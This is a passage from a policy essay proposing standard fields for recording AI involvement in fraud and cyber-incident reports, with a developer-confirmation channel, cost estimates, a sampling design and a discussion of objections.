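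The drawback is that reporters have to file a second form, which many will forget. An agency can tolerate this if the first notice offers "not checked" as an answer. A blank might mean that the reporter found no AI, didn't look or skipped the question, and an analyst can't tell which. The agency could then ask only a sample of reporters for a second answer.

### An AI block for existing forms

An AI block would be a short group of questions that each agency could add to its current form. Some of the wording already exists in the OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), which sets out 29 items, seven of them mandatory. The 29 items include a question on how the AI system relates to the incident, a space for the system's name and version, and a checkbox for use in an "unintended/wrongful way".

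The OECD list would need changes to show a trend in misuse. The date of the event and the checkbox for wrongful use are optional. One answer combines "overreliance and intentional misuse", which groups a doctor who trusted a chatbot too much with someone who used one for fraud. No item records how the reporter knows that AI was involved. Dixon and Frase's list has no such item either, though it does separate misuse and abuse by users from technical faults.

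A block of six fields would cover these gaps.

| Field | Answers | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Role of AI | Made a face, voice, image or document; wrote messages or held conversations; wrote software; ran part of the attack; other | Separates a cloned voice from a translated email |
| How the reporter knows | Not checked; checked, no sign found; suspected; supported by an artefact; confirmed by the developer | Shows how strong the evidence is |
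| Tool, if known | Name and version; online service or private copy | Links cases that involve the same tool |
| Dates | When the event happened; when someone first suspected AI | Lets analysts measure the delay |
| Other reports | Number of a police report or FBI complaint | Finds duplicates |
| Changes | Correct, add to or retract an answer, with the reason | Keeps published totals up to date |

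The first field should cover only AI that the offender used, so a bank whose own software spotted the fraud would leave it blank. Cyber forms would need one more option, for damage done by an AI system that nobody had misused. Amazon's million reports to NCMEC would not have counted as misuse under this block, because finding an old image in training data matches none of the roles.

An artefact is something that another person can examine later, such as a recording, an image or a captured program. The reporter would have to state briefly what in the artefact points to AI. A recording of a phone call isn't enough, because a call from an impersonator who didn't use AI can also be recorded.

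Suppose a customer sends $40,000 in March after a call from someone who sounds like her daughter. The bank reports the payment, selects "voice" and marks the use of AI as suspected. In April the customer finds a voicemail from the same caller. Her family would have sworn it was the daughter, but she never left it. The bank changes the answer to "supported by an artefact". In June a voice-cloning company finds the recording among its outputs, and the bank selects "confirmed" and adds the tool's name. The agency would still count the case in March, when the fraud happened.

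Agencies should publish the three levels of evidence separately. If suspected cases jumped the month after a television programme on deepfakes while confirmed cases stayed flat, the programme would be the most likely cause of the jump. A retraction should remove the case from the totals automatically but leave the original answer on file, so that analysts can see which reporters often retract.

### Asking the developer to confirm

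A bank or hospital can rarely confirm on its own that AI was used, and it may not know which AI company to ask. A neutral body could handle the exchange of information between the institution and the AI companies.

1. The bank sends the artefact, the approximate dates and a case number. It leaves out the customer's name and does not mention whether it has filed a SAR.
2. The neutral body forwards the request to every participating developer that offers the relevant kind of tool.
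3. Each developer preserves its records for those dates, so that routine deletion doesn't destroy the evidence, and searches them for a match.
4. It replies "match", "no match" or "cannot tell". For a match, it adds the date and the model. It keeps the user's identity and requests for the police, who can ask for them through a court.
5. The bank updates the AI block.

A developer can most easily find the account a criminal used when the criminal's software contacts its AI service, because the software normally needs an access key that belongs to an account. A hospital that captured the software could send the developer the key, and the developer could look up the account in minutes. A forged passport photograph is harder to trace because the criminal may have cropped or compressed it. The developer would have to compare it with stored images or look for a hidden watermark, and similar faces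 could produce a false match. Text is even harder to trace unless the developer keeps its logs and the victim keeps the exact message.

"No match" would mean only that the participating companies found nothing. The criminal might have used another service or a private copy of a model.

Banks and AI developers would both need legal protection for the exchange. US banks can share information with one another about suspected money laundering under a 2001 law that shields them from lawsuits, but AI developers generally can't join because the scheme is for financial institutions. SAR secrecy is less of an obstacle, since banks may share the underlying facts as long as they don't reveal that a SAR exists. For developers, a 1986 law limits what online services may disclose about the contents of customers' messages, and it is unclear how far this covers chatbots. In Europe, both banks and developers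 would need a lawful basis for handling personal data.

A law could permit the request and the limited reply, protect both parties from lawsuits if they act in good faith, and punish anyone who used the channel to find out what a particular person had been doing. It should also bar people from using a "match" by itself as proof that the developer's safeguards were negligent. Otherwise the developer's lawyers would probably advise always answering "cannot tell".

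Permission may not be enough. Banks' failure to share threat data with each other severely hampers the fight against fraud, according to an International Monetary Fund paper covered in American Banker's *IMF urges banks to share data to fight fraud*. Developers would need a deadline for replies, perhaps ten working days, and a named contact instead of a general inbox like the one that received OpenAI's warning to Australia.

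### What it would cost

Suppose the block adds an average of one minute to each of the 4.1 million SARs that firms filed in 2025. That is about 68,000 hours a year across the US financial industry, or the work of some 34 full-time employees. A community bank that files one SAR a week would spend less than an hour a year on it. A large bank that files 500 a day would need one more employee. These figures leave out the one-off cost of changing the software.

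One minute per report is realistic only if most employees can select "not checked" or "no sign found" and move on. At five minutes each, the reports would take about 342,000 hours in total. An analyst would also learn little from the answers about AI that employees had overlooked.

A random sample would be more informative and take less work. FinCEN's filing system could pick one SAR in a hundred after banks submit them, and the bank that filed it would then have to spend 15 minutes looking for AI use. Banks would review 41,000 reports a year, which would take about 10,250 hours, or five full-time employees. Because the system picks reports at random, a bank couldn't avoid the review by leaving the AI question blank.

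The sample would produce about 3,400 examined reports a month. If AI played a part in 2% of them one month and 3% the next, the investigators would expect to find about 68 cases and then 103. The usual test divides the change by the variation that chance would produce:

z = (0.03 − 0.02) / √(0.025 × 0.975 × 2 / 3,417) ≈ 2.6

Here 0.025 is the average of the two shares, and 3,417 is the number of reports in each month. Analysts commonly treat a z above 1.96 as unlikely to be due to chance. Since the real counts would vary around 68 and 103, a single month's comparison would exceed 1.96 about three times in four. A second month at the higher level would reveal most of the increases the first comparison missed.

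This result depends above all on investigators recognising when AI was used. If they recognised only half of the AI cases, they would find 1% and then 1.5%, and z would fall to about 1.9. Worse, they would see the same rise if the true share stayed at 2% but better training raised their recognition rate from 50% to 75%. The agency would have to test the investigators regularly with cases whose origin it already knew, including deepfakes it had made itself.

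Fifteen minutes is enough to listen to a recording, look again at a passport photograph or read a chat log, but not to track down a victim who has changed phone numbers. At two hours per report, the sample would take 82,000 hours, more than a one-minute question on every SAR would take. FinCEN could start with the 15-minute version and follow up only on the 70 or so cases a month that seemed to involve AI, plus a similar number that didn't. Developers could handle that many requests for confirmation.

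The sample also includes only SARs that banks filed, so it would miss frauds that no bank noticed. It would detect a change quickly once the reports arrived, but the frauds might be months old by then. It would also be too small to track rarer crimes. If a type of fraud made up 5% of SARs, the sample would include about 170 reports of it a month, and a rise from 2% to 3% of those reports would mean five cases instead of three.

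Cyber reports would need a different plan, because a 1% sample would include only about 38 a month. CISA expects about 45,500 reports and updates a year under its current form. Examining each one for 15 minutes would take about 11,400 hours, hardly more than the bank sample would take, so CISA could check them all, at least until mandatory reporting begins.

### Objections to the block

Firms that already object to paperwork will object to the AI block too. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that handling mandatory US cyber reports will cost billions of dollars over ten years, though they expect the benefits to be far larger. The AI block adds little to that cost, but regulators tend to add questions and seldom remove them. To limit the burden, they could drop an old question from the same form, or end the AI block after three years unless someone has published useful figures from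 it.

Poor answers are a more serious problem than slow ones. An employee with forty cases to close may choose "not checked" every time, and a drafting program may choose "suspected" every time. The random sample would expose both habits. If a bank marked AI in 0.1% of its reports and the sample found it in 2%, FinCEN would know that the bank's marks were nearly useless and could tell the bank. Clear definitions matter as well. Wei and Heim describe US car makers that, under vague rules on reporting defects, denied that faults were safety-related. One later recalled cars for those same faults.

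The block itself contains almost no personal information. The privacy risk comes from the exchange with developers, which could become a way for companies and governments to search people's conversations. The limits on the reply are therefore as important as the legal protection. The neutral body should publish how many requests it forwards, refuses and matches, so that outsiders would notice if requests rose from, say, 70 a month to 7,000.

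AI companies may also object that the reports would reveal trade secrets or damage their reputations. The block contains little that is secret, since the criminal already knows which tool was involved. Reputation is a fairer concern, because the most popular tool will probably have the most matches even if it has the best safeguards. The agency could publish totals by kind of tool and give developers their own figures privately. If it did name companies, it should also give the number of people who use each tool.

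Criminals will read whatever the agencies publish. They won't learn much from a monthly count of cloned voices, but they would from a list of the mistakes that exposed the fakes. Agencies should publish the counts and send the details only to the banks, hospitals and developers that need them. Some criminals will adapt anyway, by removing watermarks or moving to a service that doesn't take part. Artefact-backed and confirmed cases would then fall relative to suspected ones, and that change would be worth investigating.

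Openly released models are the hardest case, because no developer can confirm that a criminal used a private copy. The strongest answer for such a case is "supported by an artefact". When a cloud company runs the open model for its customers, that company could answer in the developer's place. Bommasani and colleagues suggest collecting figures from the websites that distribute open models, which can count downloads even when the developer can't. Downloads would give only a rough idea of how widely people use a model, because one person may download it several times or share a copy with many others.

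The share of confirmation requests that developers can match could offer a better clue. Suppose developers match 60% of the artefacts they receive one year and 30% the next, while the participating companies and the rules for keeping logs stay the same. Criminals have probably moved to private copies or to services outside the scheme. The agency would not know who they were or which model they used, but it would know that the AI companies' own figures had begun to understate the problem.
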